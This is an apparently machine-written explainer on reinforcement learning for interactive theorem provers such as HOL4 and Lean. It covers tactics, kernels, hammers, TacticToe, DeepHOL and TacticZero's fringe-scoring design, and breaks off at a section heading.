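# Learning to prove theorems in interactive provers, and whether such provers could help verify AI systems

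## Interactive provers, tactics and reinforcement learning

An interactive theorem prover, or interactive prover, is a program in which a person or a learned system builds a formal proof step by step, and the program checks each step. A formal proof and the statement it proves are written in an artificial language with exact rules, so a computer can decide whether each step follows. Mathematicians use these programs to check theorems, and engineers use them to prove that software and hardware behave as they should. The work is slow and needs experts. Yang, Poesia and colleagues (2024) note in *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* that verification has historically cost too much for all but the most safety-critical systems. Machine learning might take over much of the labour, and some researchers hope this would eventually make it possible to prove things about AI systems themselves.

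The three provers that matter most here are HOL4, Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq). HOL4 descends from a system that Mike Gordon built at Cambridge for reasoning about hardware. It uses higher-order logic, which allows statements about functions and properties as well as individual objects. The Lean website describes Lean as a programming language and proof assistant, another name for an interactive prover. Rocq and Lean have similar foundations. In both, a statement is a type in a programming language and a proof is a piece of code of that type.

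### Goals, tactics and arguments

Users of these systems usually work backwards from the theorem, which is the first goal (a statement still to be proved). They enter a tactic, a command that either closes the goal or replaces it with subgoals whose proofs suffice for it, and repeat this until no goals remain. Many tactics also need arguments, which can be names of earlier theorems (premises) or terms (expressions such as variables).

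Tactics go back to Robin Milner. His first proof checker, Stanford LCF, dates from 1972 and had a fixed set of commands for splitting goals. Gordon recounts in *From LCF to HOL* how Milner's next system let users program their own commands, which Milner named tactics. A tactic can therefore range from a one-line rule that moves an assumption out of the way to a long automatic search.

*TacticZero* (Wu, Walder and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that learned to prove theorems in HOL4. The paper illustrates every part of the process with a trivial theorem, p ∧ q ⇒ p ∧ q, which means that if p and q are both true, then p and q are both true.

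The first tactic is `rpt strip_tac`, which takes no arguments and breaks the statement down as far as it can. It leaves two subgoals, p ⇒ q ⇒ p and p ⇒ q ⇒ q. (HOL4 keeps p and q in a separate list of assumptions, but Wu and colleagues simplify this by writing chained arrows.) The user must prove both subgoals and might start with p ⇒ q ⇒ p. Since p is either true or false, the user could try each case by using the tactic `Induct_on` with the term p as its argument. Another option is `simp`, the simplifier, which takes a list of theorems to simplify with. Here the list can be empty.

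| Tactic applied to p ⇒ q ⇒ p | Goals then left in the whole proof |
|---|---|
| none yet | p ⇒ q ⇒ p, and p ⇒ q ⇒ q |
| `Induct_on 'p'` | T ⇒ q ⇒ T, and F ⇒ q ⇒ F, and p ⇒ q ⇒ q |
| `simp[]` | p ⇒ q ⇒ q |

Induction turns two goals into three. Simplification leaves one, and a second `simp[]` finishes the proof.

The induction was still a valid step. All three of the goals it leaves are true and easy, and a user who carried on would have a proof of five tactics instead of three. On a harder theorem, a similar step can leave the user stuck, because a tactic guarantees only that proving the subgoals is enough to prove the goal. The subgoals may be harder than the original goal, and some tactics can turn a true goal into a false one. HOL4 gives no warning when this happens. An experienced user notices that the goals have got worse and backtracks, and a learned system has to acquire the same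 habit.

### Why a prover can accept proofs from an untrusted source

Neural networks make mistakes, but they can still be used to write proofs because the kernel, a small part of the prover, checks every inference.

HOL4 inherits its kernel design from Milner, who created the programming language ML for the purpose. In this design, a theorem is a protected type of value. The only predefined theorems are the axioms, and only the logic's rules of inference can produce new ones. ML's type checker rejects any program that tries to make a theorem in another way. A tactic can therefore contain bugs, guess at random or call a neural network, and the worst it can normally do is fail to produce a theorem. Rocq and Lean provide the same protection differently. Their tactics produce a proof term, a complete record of the proof, which the kernel then checks. HOL4 saves space by not keeping such a record,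 but a record allows independent programs to recheck the proof.

So the search for a proof doesn't need to be reliable. Failed attempts waste only computing time, and a proof that passes the prover's check counts as much as one written by a logician.

The Lean reference manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberately deceptive ones, partly because a tactic's code can do anything on the machine that runs it. For such proofs it recommends a tool called comparator. Someone trustworthy writes the theorem statement in a separate file. The tool then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, checks that it proves exactly that statement using only permitted axioms, and can run several independently written kernels on it. The extra kernels help because a kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) reports one soundness bug, found and fixed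 during work on verifying Lean's kernel. A kernel also cannot check whether the theorem statement says what its author intended.

### Counting the choices

If wrong guesses are harmless, why not simply try everything? Some arithmetic shows why.

Wu and colleagues gave their system nine tactics. Two take a single theorem as argument, four take a list of theorems, one takes a term and two take nothing. HOL4's library has thousands of theorems, but suppose there were only 1,000 and each list could hold at most two. Each of the four list-taking tactics would then have 500,501 versions, and the nine tactics together would allow about two million commands for a single goal. Wu and colleagues cut each tactic off after a tenth of a second, so trying all two million commands could take more than two days. There are roughly 3 × 10³¹ possible sequences of five such commands. If lists held five theorems,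 there would be more than eight trillion possible lists.

This still leaves out choosing a goal and deciding whether to continue or return to an earlier attempt. It also understates the difficulty of choosing terms, since a term can be any expression and there are infinitely many.

Wu and colleagues tested something close to blind search. They ran breadth-first search (try every option at one depth before going deeper) and depth-first search (follow one line as far as it goes), with tactics and arguments picked at random. These came second from the bottom among the baselines, which suggests that searching in a systematic order helps little when the moves are bad.

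### Hammers

Long before anyone trained a network to pick tactics, engineers were handing goals to automatic provers. These provers, such as Vampire and E, search for proofs without human help, but in simpler logics than those of HOL4 or Lean. A tool called a hammer connects them to an interactive prover. As Zhu, Clune and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer*, a hammer selects premises from the library that might be enough to prove the goal, translates the goal and premises into the automatic prover's language and, if that prover succeeds, rebuilds its proof inside the interactive one. The first hammer was Sledgehammer, for the prover Isabelle, and Zhu and colleagues consider it still the most successful. Blanchette, Kaliszyk and colleagues, in *Hammering towards QED*, call hammers a "one-stroke" tool for difficult lemmas.

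*Hammering with Vampire in Lean* (Bodingbauer and Kovács, 2026) describes a hammer that adds the negation of the goal to the premises and translates them all for Vampire, which then looks for a contradiction. If Vampire finds one, the tool replays each step of the argument as a small lemma in Lean and joins the lemmas into a proof. Lean's kernel checks this proof, so nobody has to trust Vampire, the translation or the replay. With ten seconds per theorem, the tool proved 96,289 of 196,083 theorems from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library.

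That is an impressive 49%, but Bodingbauer and Kovács helped the tool considerably by giving it the premises that the original proofs had used. Finding those premises in a library of this size is itself a hard problem. Zhu and colleagues trained a neural network to do it. It turns the goal and every available premise into vectors and picks the premises whose vectors lie closest to the goal's. Their hammer solved 21% more goals with it than with existing premise selectors.

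A hammer either closes a goal or fails. When it fails, the user learns very little about how to split the goal into easier ones. In practice, a hammer serves as a powerful tactic alongside others, and someone still has to reduce the proof to goals it can close.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and reward, without examples of correct behaviour to copy. Researchers usually model this as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a numerical reward, which depend only on the current state and action. In theorem proving, the state is the set of goals still open, together with any earlier attempts the system could return to. An action is a choice of goal, tactic and arguments. The environment is an interactive prover such as HOL4 or Lean.

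The policy is the learned rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. In this field it is normally a neural network with adjustable parameters θ. Training aims to raise the expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards, where a reward that arrives m steps later is multiplied by γᵐ. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

Suppose a finished proof of the p-and-q theorem earns 1, everything else earns 0, and γ is 0.99. The proof with three tactics has a return of 0.99², or about 0.98, measured from its first step. The proof with the detour through induction takes five tactics and has a return of 0.99⁴, or about 0.96. So discounting slightly favors shorter proofs.

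Policy gradient methods change θ in the direction that raises the expected return. The classic one is REINFORCE, from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. After each attempt it makes the following change for every step k, here in the notation of the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024):

θ ← θ + η γᵏ⁻¹ Gₖ ∇θ log πθ(aₖ | sₖ)

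Here πθ(aₖ | sₖ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took, aₖ, in state sₖ. The gradient ∇θ log πθ(aₖ | sₖ) is the direction in which to move θ to make that action more likely. Gₖ is the return from step k onwards, and η sets the size of the step. The update makes each action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it, or less likely if that return was negative. Many versions subtract a baseline from Gₖ, such as the expected return from that state, so that a below-average return also makes an action less likely. Williams proved that for immediate rewards the average update never points away from higher expected reward.

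REINFORCE suits provers because it requires the gradient of the policy but not of the environment. HOL4 can therefore remain a black box that returns new subgoals, an error or a finished proof.

It also has two weaknesses that matter a great deal for proofs. The first is that it credits every step in a successful attempt. In the five-step proof above, `Induct_on 'p'` becomes more likely along with the useful tactics, and the difference shows only over many attempts. The second, more serious weakness is that if only a finished proof earns a reward and no attempt finishes, every return is zero and θ does not change. With millions of possible commands per goal, an untrained policy will fail to finish any proof of most hard theorems, so much of the work in this field goes into rewards for partial progress.

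### What it means to verify a program

Formal verification of a program needs a specification, which is a formal statement of what the program must or must never do. It also needs a model of the program, a mathematical description of what happens when it runs. The proof shows that the model meets the specification.

*Introduction to HOL* (Myreen, 2024) works through a small example, a compiler verified in HOL4. The source language has only numbers, variables and addition. The target machine has numbered storage places and three instructions, which store a constant, copy a value, and add two values. To compile "variable 0 plus 3" with the result going to place 1, the compiler emits three instructions that copy place 0 to place 1, put 3 in place 2, and store the sum of places 1 and 2 in place 1. If variable 0 holds 4, place 1 ends up holding 7.

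The model defines how source expressions evaluate, how each instruction changes the storage, and what the compiler emits. The specification is that, for every expression that evaluates to a result, if the storage agrees with the variables and keeps them all below place k, then running the compiled code leaves the result in place k and everything below k unchanged. Testing could not establish this, because there are infinitely many expressions.

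But the theorem is about Myreen's model, in which storage places hold natural numbers of any size, whereas a register in a real processor has a fixed width and overflows. The proof is correct, but it does not rule out a wrong sum on a real chip. Doing so would require adding register width to the model and proving the theorem again.

The proof is six lines of tactics and begins with induction on how the expression evaluates. In one line, which handles the second half of a sum, Myreen had to supply two terms by hand: k+1 and the state of the storage after the code for the first half has run. Neither is the name of a library theorem, and the second is not a variable, so a system that picks its arguments from a list of known theorems and variables could not have written that line.

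For larger programs, building a faithful model of the code is a substantial part of the work. A program written in Lean is already in the language of the proofs. Slides from Lean (2026) list Aeneas, a tool that translates Rust, a language common in systems software, into Lean so that the proof can be done there. Myreen and colleagues' model for CakeML, a compiler for a large part of the programming language ML, extends down to the machine code of an ordinary 64-bit x86 processor, and they carried out the whole proof in HOL4.

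## TacticToe and DeepHOL: learned tactics with a fixed search

TacticToe was built for HOL4 and DeepHOL for HOL Light, a smaller related prover, both in the late 2010s. Both systems learned which tactic to apply and which premises to give it. Each relied mostly on a hand-written search procedure to choose which goal to work on and when to backtrack.

Gauthier, Kaliszyk and Urban (2018) described the first version of TacticToe in a paper of the same name. The team then rebuilt much of the system, as they explain in a longer paper, also called *TacticToe* (Gauthier, Kaliszyk and colleagues, 2018).

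### How TacticToe learns from human proofs

TacticToe learns from the human-written proofs in HOL4's library. It splits each proof into single tactics and wraps each tactic in a function that saves the tactic's code and the goal it is applied to. Rebuilding the library then fills a database with goal-tactic pairs. Gauthier and colleagues give the example of a theorem about applying a function to every element of two joined lists. The human proof strips a quantifier, inducts on the first list, and closes both resulting cases with the same rewriting tactic. Since the rewriting tactic runs on two goals, this proof adds four pairs.

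To choose a tactic for a new goal, TacticToe looks up the most similar goals in the database, a method called k-nearest neighbours. It describes each goal by a set of features, such as the names of its constants and variables, their types, and subexpressions with the variables blanked out. The similarity of goals a and b is

sim(a, b) = Σ w(f)⁶, summed over the features f that a and b share

Rarer features have a larger weight w(f), which is raised to the sixth power, so a feature with twice the weight counts 64 times as much. Two goals that share a rare function are therefore close, and a shared equals sign adds almost nothing to their similarity. The tactics paired with the closest goals rank first. The method needs no neural network and can make hundreds of predictions per second.

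Choosing arguments for the tactics was harder. In the first version, each recorded tactic kept the arguments its human author had given it, so these tactics could not use a theorem that nobody had yet passed to a tactic. Gauthier and colleagues worked around this with a "small hammer", which picks 8 or 16 likely premises and gives them to Metis, an automatic prover inside HOL4, to try for a fraction of a second. The later version also replaced each list of theorems in a recorded tactic with the 16 theorems most similar to the current goal. On 273 theorems that the team used for tuning, this raised the number proved from 156 to 199, a larger gain than any other change produced.

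The later version did nothing similar for terms. It could reuse a human's `Cases_on 'n'` on another goal with a variable n, but it could not make up a new term.

### From A* to Monte Carlo tree search

Even a good ranking is often wrong, so TacticToe keeps a tree of partial attempts. Each node holds the list of goals that a tactic produced. Within a node, TacticToe always works on the first unproved goal. The search procedure decides which node to extend.

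The first version of TacticToe adapted A*, a standard method for finding short routes, which ranks partial routes by the distance already covered and an estimate of the distance left. Its estimate was the similarity score of the best tactic not yet tried at that node. On 860 training theorems, a search using only this score proved 179. Adding increasingly strong penalties for depth and repeated attempts raised this to 205, and dropping the score raised it to 211. The best rule chose the node with the largest 0.8^(d+w), where d is the node's depth and w is the number of tactics already tried on its goal. This rule involved no learning, although the similarity score was still useful for ranking tactics.

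With the small hammer added, this version proved 39.42% of 7,902 HOL4 theorems in five seconds each, learning only from proofs that came earlier in the library. The best single strategy of HOL(y)Hammer, HOL4's existing hammer, proved 32.35%. Without the small hammer, TacticToe proved 29.73%, so it needed an automatic prover's help to beat HOL(y)Hammer. With that help, TacticToe proved 1,335 theorems that HOL(y)Hammer did not, and HOL(y)Hammer proved 776 that TacticToe did not.

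The later version replaced A* with Monte Carlo tree search, which balances promising branches against neglected ones. In each round, the program starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest value. When no child's value is high enough, it stops and applies the next tactic in the ranking. It then updates the statistics of every node on the path. The value of a child is

average evaluation + c × p × √N / (1 + n)

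N is the number of visits to the parent and n the number of visits to the child. The prior p is 1/2 for the child of the top-ranked tactic, 1/4 for the second and 1/8 for the third. Gauthier and colleagues got the best results with c = 2. Suppose the program has visited a parent 16 times, its first child 13 times and its second child twice. The second term is then about 0.29 for the first child and 0.67 for the second. The program will go to the second child unless the first child's average evaluation is at least 0.38 higher.

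The evaluation is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates whether a list of goals is worth pursuing, again by comparing the list with similar recorded ones. This was the learned part of the search, and it barely helped. TacticToe proved 203 of the 273 tuning theorems with it and 199 without it.

In the full test, TacticToe proved 4,760 of 7,164 theorems (66.4%) with a limit of 60 seconds each, while the automatic prover E proved 2,472 (34.5%). TacticToe's earlier 39% is not directly comparable, because it came from a different set of theorems and a shorter time limit. The longer limit explains little of the gain, since TacticToe found 90% of its proofs within ten seconds, and better tactic arguments probably explain more.

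TacticToe's lead over E was largest where proofs need induction. It proved 79.5% of the theorems about lists, compared with 26.5% for E, while the two proved almost the same share of theorems about real numbers. Some of TacticToe's proofs were much shorter than the human ones. For one theorem about surjective functions, the human proof uses 15 tactics, while TacticToe's unfolds the definitions and calls Metis. HOL4 takes 50 milliseconds to check TacticToe's proof, compared with 2 milliseconds for the human one, because Metis has to repeat its search.

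Adding TacticToe's own proofs to its database had little effect on how many theorems it proved. In the first version, the number fell from 2,349 to 2,343. In the later version, the success rate rose by less than one percent.

### DeepHOL trains on its own proofs

Bansal, Loos and colleagues at Google Research (2019) had more success with this idea. *HOList* introduced DeepHOL and a benchmark of 29,462 HOL Light theorems, many of them from the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to pack spheres.

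DeepHOL's neural network has two parts. One turns the goal into a vector, which a final layer uses to score each of 41 tactics. The other turns every available theorem into a vector, and a small additional network scores how useful each theorem would be as an argument for this goal. Tactics that take lists of theorems receive the highest-scoring ones. Bansal and colleagues left out tactics that need terms. DeepHOL's breadth-first search tries highly ranked tactics on all goals, so it doesn't choose between them.

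In each round of the training loop, a thousand processor cores use the latest version of the network to attempt 2,000 randomly chosen theorems. Each proof they find becomes new training data, alongside examples from human proofs. Bansal and colleagues call this reinforcement learning, but unlike REINFORCE, it trains the network to imitate successful proofs, including its own, and failed attempts add no examples. The best network trained only on human proofs proved 32.65% of 3,225 theorems held back from training. A smaller network trained in the loop proved 38.9%.

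### Learning without human proofs

In *Learning to Reason in Large Theories without Imitation* (2019), Bansal, Szegedy and colleagues then trained without human proofs. The training loop stalled almost immediately and ended at 7.0%. Each proof step has about 10,000 possible premises, and an untrained network seldom picks the right ones. Without new proofs there is no new training data, so the network doesn't improve.

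They solved this by using a simple text search to choose at least half of the premises during training. The search treats the goal as a query and the earlier theorems as documents. It compares them by tf-idf (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a standard way of weighting words by rarity. A symbol that occurs in nᵢ of N theorems gets the weight log(N/nᵢ). In a library of 10,000 theorems, a symbol found in ten of them would weigh 6.9, and one found in half of them only 0.7. Each formula becomes a vector of its symbols' weights, and the search returns the theorems whose vectors are closest in direction to the goal's.

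Most of the premises found this way are useless for the proof, so the method depends on tactics that tolerate irrelevant arguments. Bansal and colleagues tested this by adding random theorems to steps from human proofs. HOL Light's built-in first-order prover still succeeded 87% of the time with eight extra theorems, but only 6% of the time with 32. Rewriting was more robust, and its result stayed the same in 73% of cases with 32 extra theorems.

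After a successful proof, the system reruns each step with one premise removed at a time and discards every premise that made no difference. The network trains on the remaining premises and treats the discarded ones as examples of what not to choose. Without this pruning, it would learn to choose the unneeded premises that the text search retrieved.

| Training | Held-out theorems proved |
|---|---|
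| Human proofs only, no loop | 49.95% |
| Loop, no human proofs, no text search | 7.0% |
| Loop, no human proofs, with text search | 56.3% |
| Loop with human proofs and text search | 59.9% |

All four rows use the same type of network, which is newer than the original DeepHOL's. The system without human proofs beat pure imitation because it used the loop. Adding human proofs to the loop gained a further 3.6 points. One run of the loop took five days and used more than 25 years of processor time.

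The network also learned more about choosing premises than it could have got from the text search. When Bansal and colleagues had the text search choose all the premises and the network choose only the tactics, the system proved 43% of the theorems at some point during training, compared with 64% when the network also chose premises.

"Without imitation" here means only that the system never saw a human proof. It still worked through theorems that people had stated and put in order, and it could use all the earlier ones as premises. This order gives a considerable hint about how to prove later theorems, because a well-organised library puts useful lemmas before the theorems that need them.

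### The two limits that TacticZero addressed

Wu and colleagues noted that most of these systems depended on human proofs, which caused two problems. A library usually has only one or two proofs of each theorem, and these may not be the best ones. Such systems are also less useful in fields where few proofs exist. DeepHOL had already shown a way around this dependence, though Wu and colleagues pointed out that it relied on a hand-designed score to find premises.

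The other weakness was the fixed search. Breadth-first search makes many slow calls to the prover and keeps many goals that don't lead to a proof. TacticToe's tree search adapts during a single proof because it updates its averages every round, but it discards them when the proof ends. TacticZero instead jointly learns which attempt to continue and which tactic and arguments to use.

### Later work in HOL4

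In *Learned Provability Likelihood for Tactical Search*, Gauthier (2021) tried to improve TacticToe's estimates of which goals it could prove. He trained a neural network on 188,409 goals from TacticToe's successful searches, labelled by whether the search had proved them. He also changed the search to divide its visits almost evenly among the goals in a node, instead of finishing the first goal before starting the next. A goal that is unlikely to be proved can therefore lower the node's score early on.

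The network classified 84.7% of unfamiliar goals correctly, only slightly better than always answering "unproved", since 82% of the examples were unproved goals. With the network, TacticToe proved 8,913 of 15,948 theorems within 30 seconds each, compared with 8,812 without it. HOL4's users may benefit more from a new function that suggests the beginning of a proof when the search fails to finish one.

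Dekhil, Rashid and Tahar (2025) took on a smaller task in *Proof Recommendation System for the HOL4 Theorem Prover*. They trained RoBERTa, a language model, to recommend the next tactic from the sequence of tactics used so far. The model doesn't receive the goal as input or predict the tactics' arguments. On the combined data, which contained 162 different tactics, its top seven recommendations included the right tactic 89.8% of the time.

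Most of that data came from Dekhil and colleagues' own research group, and they attribute the high scores partly to its uniform style. On HOL4's theory of real arithmetic, the figure was 64.3%, and it fell to 29.4% when the model had to predict two tactics ahead. The user still has to run the proof, and Dekhil and colleagues list complete proofs and tree search as future work.

Two of TacticToe's creators, Josef Urban and Kaliszyk, have since turned to general language models and other provers. Paulson reports in *AI and Isabelle* that Urban formalized a large part of a standard topology textbook in 130,000 lines within about three months, by running ChatGPT or Claude in a long feedback loop with a prover called Megalodon. Urban later did the same in HOL Light and Isabelle. Kaliszyk (2026) describes similar work in Isabelle in *Formal Proof with LLMs*, more than 90% of it new to Isabelle's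 library. Suggestions from automatic provers still helped, as they had in TacticToe, but the model's tendency to persist sometimes made the search grow out of control.

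## TacticZero: choosing the goal, the tactic and its arguments

TacticZero keeps every unfinished attempt it has made on a theorem and learns which one to continue. At each step, its policy networks choose an attempt, a tactic and the tactic's arguments. The system always applies the tactic to the first goal in the chosen attempt. Wu and colleagues use REINFORCE to train the networks jointly, with rewards for finished proofs and smaller rewards for progress.

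### A state holds every attempt so far

Wu and colleagues define a fringe as a set of goals that together suffice to prove the main theorem. A state is a numbered list of fringes. The initial state has one fringe, which contains only the main theorem.

An action is a tuple (i, j, t, c), where i is the index of a fringe, j is the index of a goal in that fringe, t is a tactic and c is a list of arguments, which may be empty. If HOL4 applies the tactic successfully, the program keeps fringe i and adds a copy to the end of the list of fringes, with the new subgoals in place of goal j. If the tactic fails, changes nothing or runs out of time, the state stays the same.

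In *Reinforcement Learning for Interactive Theorem Proving in HOL4*, a 2020 talk on an earlier version of TacticZero, Wu, Norrish and colleagues traced a search for a proof of p ∧ q ⇒ p ∧ q. Fringes and goals are numbered from 0.

| Fringe | Goal | Tactic and arguments | New fringe |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | start | 0: p ∧ q ⇒ p ∧ q |
| 0 | 0 | `strip_tac` | 1: p ⇒ q ⇒ p, and p ⇒ q ⇒ q |
| 1 | 0 | `simp[]` | 2: p ⇒ q ⇒ q |
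| 1 | 0 | `Induct_on 'p'` | 3: p ⇒ q ⇒ q, and F ⇒ q ⇒ F, and T ⇒ q ⇒ T |
| 2 | 0 | `simp[]` | 4: empty |

(The first step is simplified. The agent's `strip_tac` removes one layer at a time, and many of its real proofs begin with two or three of them in a row.)

After simplifying the first goal, the agent returns to fringe 1 and tries induction on the same goal, which leaves three goals. It then abandons that attempt and continues from fringe 2, where the next tactic produces an empty fringe, fringe 4, and ends the search. The program recovers the proof by tracing fringe 4 back to fringe 2, then fringe 1, then fringe 0. The induction isn't on this path, so the proof has three tactics.

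The agent therefore needs no special command for backtracking. It backtracks by picking an older fringe, and it can go back any number of steps at once.

The search keeps every fringe, but the number stays small. Each step adds at most one, and Wu and colleagues allow 50 steps per theorem, so a state never holds more than 51. Copying goals between fringes wastes some work, though. Fringes 1, 2 and 3 all contain the goal p ⇒ q ⇒ q, and proving it in one leaves it open in the other two. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for Lean and two other proving environments that avoids this by keeping a graph of goals. Different attempts can share a goal in the graph, so one proof of it counts for all of them.

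The list of fringes also contains no record of failures. When a tactic fails, the state is unchanged, so the policy gives every action the same probability as before. The agent tries something else only because it samples its actions from these probabilities. If the policy gave a failing command a probability of 90%, the agent would try it nine times on average before trying anything different.

### Turning expressions into 256 numbers

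Neural networks take numbers as input, so Wu and colleagues represent each HOL4 expression as a vector of 256 numbers. They first write the expression in Polish notation, which puts each operator before the things it applies to and so needs no brackets. In this notation, p ∧ q ⇒ p ∧ q becomes ⇒ ∧ p q ∧ p q.

An autoencoder then compresses this sequence of symbols. Its encoder turns the sequence into 256 numbers, and its decoder is trained to rebuild the sequence from them. Wu and colleagues trained both on 4,360 definitions and theorems from HOL4's library before the agent attempted any proofs. The agent uses the encoder's output but does not change the encoder as it learns.

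The autoencoder turned out to be a weak part of the design. It learns whatever helps to rebuild an expression, which may have little to do with how to prove it. In *BAIT*, a comparison of learning methods for interactive provers, Lamont, Norrish and colleagues (2024) looked for the library expressions whose vectors were closest to each other. They did this for the original encoder and for a new one, a graph neural network that works on the tree of an expression's parts. Three of their examples are below.

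| Expression | Closest with the new encoder | Closest with the original encoder |
|---|---|---|
| s ⊆ t ⇔ s ∪ t = t | s DIFF t = ∅ ⇔ s ⊆ t | SURJ f s t ⇔ IMAGE f s = t |
| diag(A) = diag(Aᵀ) | R = (Rᵀ)ᵀ | FINITE(POW(s)) ⇔ FINITE(s) |
| s ∪ t = t ∪ s | s ∪ (t ∪ u) = (s ∪ t) ∪ u | s ∩ t = t ∩ s |

The first expression is about subsets and unions. Its nearest neighbour under the original encoder involves neither and is about functions that map one set onto another. The two look alike on the page because both have a relation on the left, then ⇔, then an equation ending in t. The expressions in the last row also look alike, since swapping ∪ for ∩ turns one into the other. An encoder trained to reproduce symbols would plausibly pick up this kind of likeness.

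Lamont and colleagues then replaced only TacticZero's encoder. On 237 theorems held back from training, the agent proved 43.0% in one attempt with the original encoder, 63.3% with a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) and 64.6% with the graph network. The original paper had reported 49.2% with the original encoder, and Lamont and colleagues suspect that their longer training made that agent overfit.

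Both new encoders had first learned to predict which premises a HOL4 proof would use. The original encoder was also based on a transformer, so the 20-point gain from replacing it with another transformer suggests that this training task mattered more than the type of network.

### Scoring the attempts

To choose a fringe, the agent first scores each goal. A network called V_goal takes the goal's 256 numbers and returns a single number, which is meant to represent how easy the goal is to prove. The score of a fringe is the sum of the scores of its goals:

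v(fringe) = Σ V_goal(g), summed over the goals g in the fringe

A softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

π(fringe i) = exp(vᵢ) / Σₖ exp(vₖ)

The agent draws a fringe at random with these probabilities, so a fringe with a higher score is more likely to be chosen. A fringe that scores one point higher than another is e (about 2.7) times as likely to be chosen.

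Unlike TacticToe's running averages, V_goal's training carries over to the next theorem. If the agent returns to an older fringe and then finishes the proof, REINFORCE makes that choice more likely by raising that fringe's score relative to the others. Goals similar to those in that fringe will then tend to score higher in later searches too.

However, V_goal does not change during a search. A fringe that has led to ten dead ends keeps its original score, whereas TacticToe's averages would have fallen. The probabilities change only because new fringes join the list, and in a long search this makes it harder for the agent to keep working on a promising fringe. Suppose the newest fringe has a score of 2.2 and 30 older ones have a score of 0. The newest then has a weight of about 9 and the others a combined weight of 30, so the agent will pick the newest only 23% of the time.

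Wu and colleagues describe the mechanism as a way to discard dead ends and restart from more promising places. In one example, the agent proves that if x belongs to a set s, then f(x) belongs to the image of s under f. It tries several fringes that lead nowhere and returns to earlier ones, in an order that is neither breadth-first nor depth-first. Learned backtracking helped in their tests, where the full agent proved 132 theorems and a version that always extended the latest fringe proved 112.

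### Do the sums make sense?

Wu and colleagues justify adding the scores by treating the outputs of V_goal as logits and assuming that each goal's chance of being solved is independent of the others. A logit, or log-odds, is another way to express a probability p:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

It is zero at 50%, positive above that and negative below.

The following calculation is not in the paper. Suppose one fringe contains a single goal that the agent has a 90% chance of proving. The odds are 9 to 1, so the fringe's score is ln 9, or about 2.2. Another fringe contains two such goals, so its score is about 4.4. The softmax gives the two fringes weights of 9 and 81, so the agent picks the one with two goals 90% of the time. But the chance of proving both goals is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so the correct log-odds for that fringe would be about 1.45, lower than the 2.2 for the single goal.

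Adding log-odds is wrong here because it multiplies odds, while the chance of proving everything in a fringe is a product of probabilities. Under this rule, adding any goal with a better than even chance of being proved raises a fringe's score, however many goals the fringe already has.

To see how much this could matter, suppose every goal in the p-and-q search has a 90% chance and the agent has just produced fringe 3.

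| Fringe | Goals | Chance of proving them all | Score | Probability of being chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the theorem) | 1 | 90% | 2.2 | 1.1% |
| 1 (after stripping) | 2 | 81% | 4.4 | 9.8% |
| 2 (after simplifying) | 1 | 90% | 2.2 | 1.1% |
| 3 (after induction) | 3 | 73% | 6.6 | 88.0% |

The agent would almost always continue with the induction, the least promising fringe, even though fringe 2 is one step from a finished proof.

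The trained agent may not behave this way, because nothing in the training forces V_goal to produce log-odds. REINFORCE adjusts the network to raise the expected return, and the network can output any number, including negative ones. If its outputs were the logarithms of probabilities, adding them would be correct under the independence assumption. A goal with a 90% chance of being proved would score −0.11, two such goals would score −0.21 together, and each extra goal would make a fringe less attractive.

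The sign of the scores therefore matters. Fringes 1 and 2 both contain p ⇒ q ⇒ q, which adds the same amount to each and doesn't affect the choice between them. Fringe 1 also contains p ⇒ q ⇒ p, which the agent has already closed in fringe 2. The agent prefers fringe 2 only if V_goal gives p ⇒ q ⇒ p a negative score. If the score is positive, the agent prefers fringe 1, where it still has to prove that goal. Training has to push the scores of ordinary provable goals below zero, which is odd because easier goals are supposed to have higher scores. REINFORCE can learn this because fringes with fewer goals more often lead to a reward.

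Other systems multiply probabilities instead. In HyperTree Proof Search, the value of a goal is the product of the values of its subgoals, where a solved subgoal counts as 1. Gauthier's later version of TacticToe does the same. Under this rule, two goals at 90% have a combined value of 0.81 and one has a value of 0.9, and closing a goal can never lower the value of an attempt.

These systems assume independence too, which is often wrong. For example, the two cases of an induction may depend on the same missing lemma, and then the agent will probably prove both or neither. Gauthier therefore regards his product as a lower bound.

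### Why the agent can always take the first goal

In practice, the second part of an action, j, is always 0, so the agent works on the first goal in the fringe it has chosen. It learns which attempt to pursue, but not which goal to work on first.

In HOL4, the order in which subgoals are proved makes no logical difference. When a tactic replaces a goal with subgoals, it also returns a function called a justification, which builds a theorem for the goal once it has theorems for all the subgoals, whichever was proved first. According to the documentation of HOL's *expand* command, each time the user proves a subgoal, HOL passes the resulting theorem to the parent goal's justification, and after the last subgoal it proves the parent.

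In Lean, the order can matter because two goals can share an undecided value. *LeanTree* (2025), which describes a tool for splitting Lean proofs into separate goals, gives an example. To prove 2 ≤ 5, a user can apply the theorem that a ≤ b and b ≤ c imply a ≤ c. This leaves the goals 2 ≤ m and m ≤ 5, where m is still undecided. Choosing m = 7 solves the first goal but makes the second one false. LeanTree therefore separates only goals that share no undecided value. Lample and colleagues also check for shared values before they split Lean goals. Later systems such as *NanoProof* (2026) can work on independent goals separately.

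Even in HOL4, the order of the goals affects how much time a search wastes. If one of three goals is false, an agent that takes them in order may spend most of its 50 steps on the other two, whereas a mathematician who suspects the false one will usually look at it first. Gauthier found a related problem in the earlier TacticToe, where the rewards for a list of goals depended entirely on the first unproved one.

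TacticZero suffers less from this because V_goal scores every goal in a fringe. A low enough score for the last goal can steer the agent away from the fringe before it has tried any tactic on that goal. This works only if the network can recognize a hopeless goal from the 256 numbers that represent it.

The position of new subgoals also matters. In the talk's example, induction puts its two new cases after the existing goal, so an agent that continued from fringe 3 would work on p ⇒ q ⇒ q before finding out whether the induction had helped.

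### Choosing a tactic

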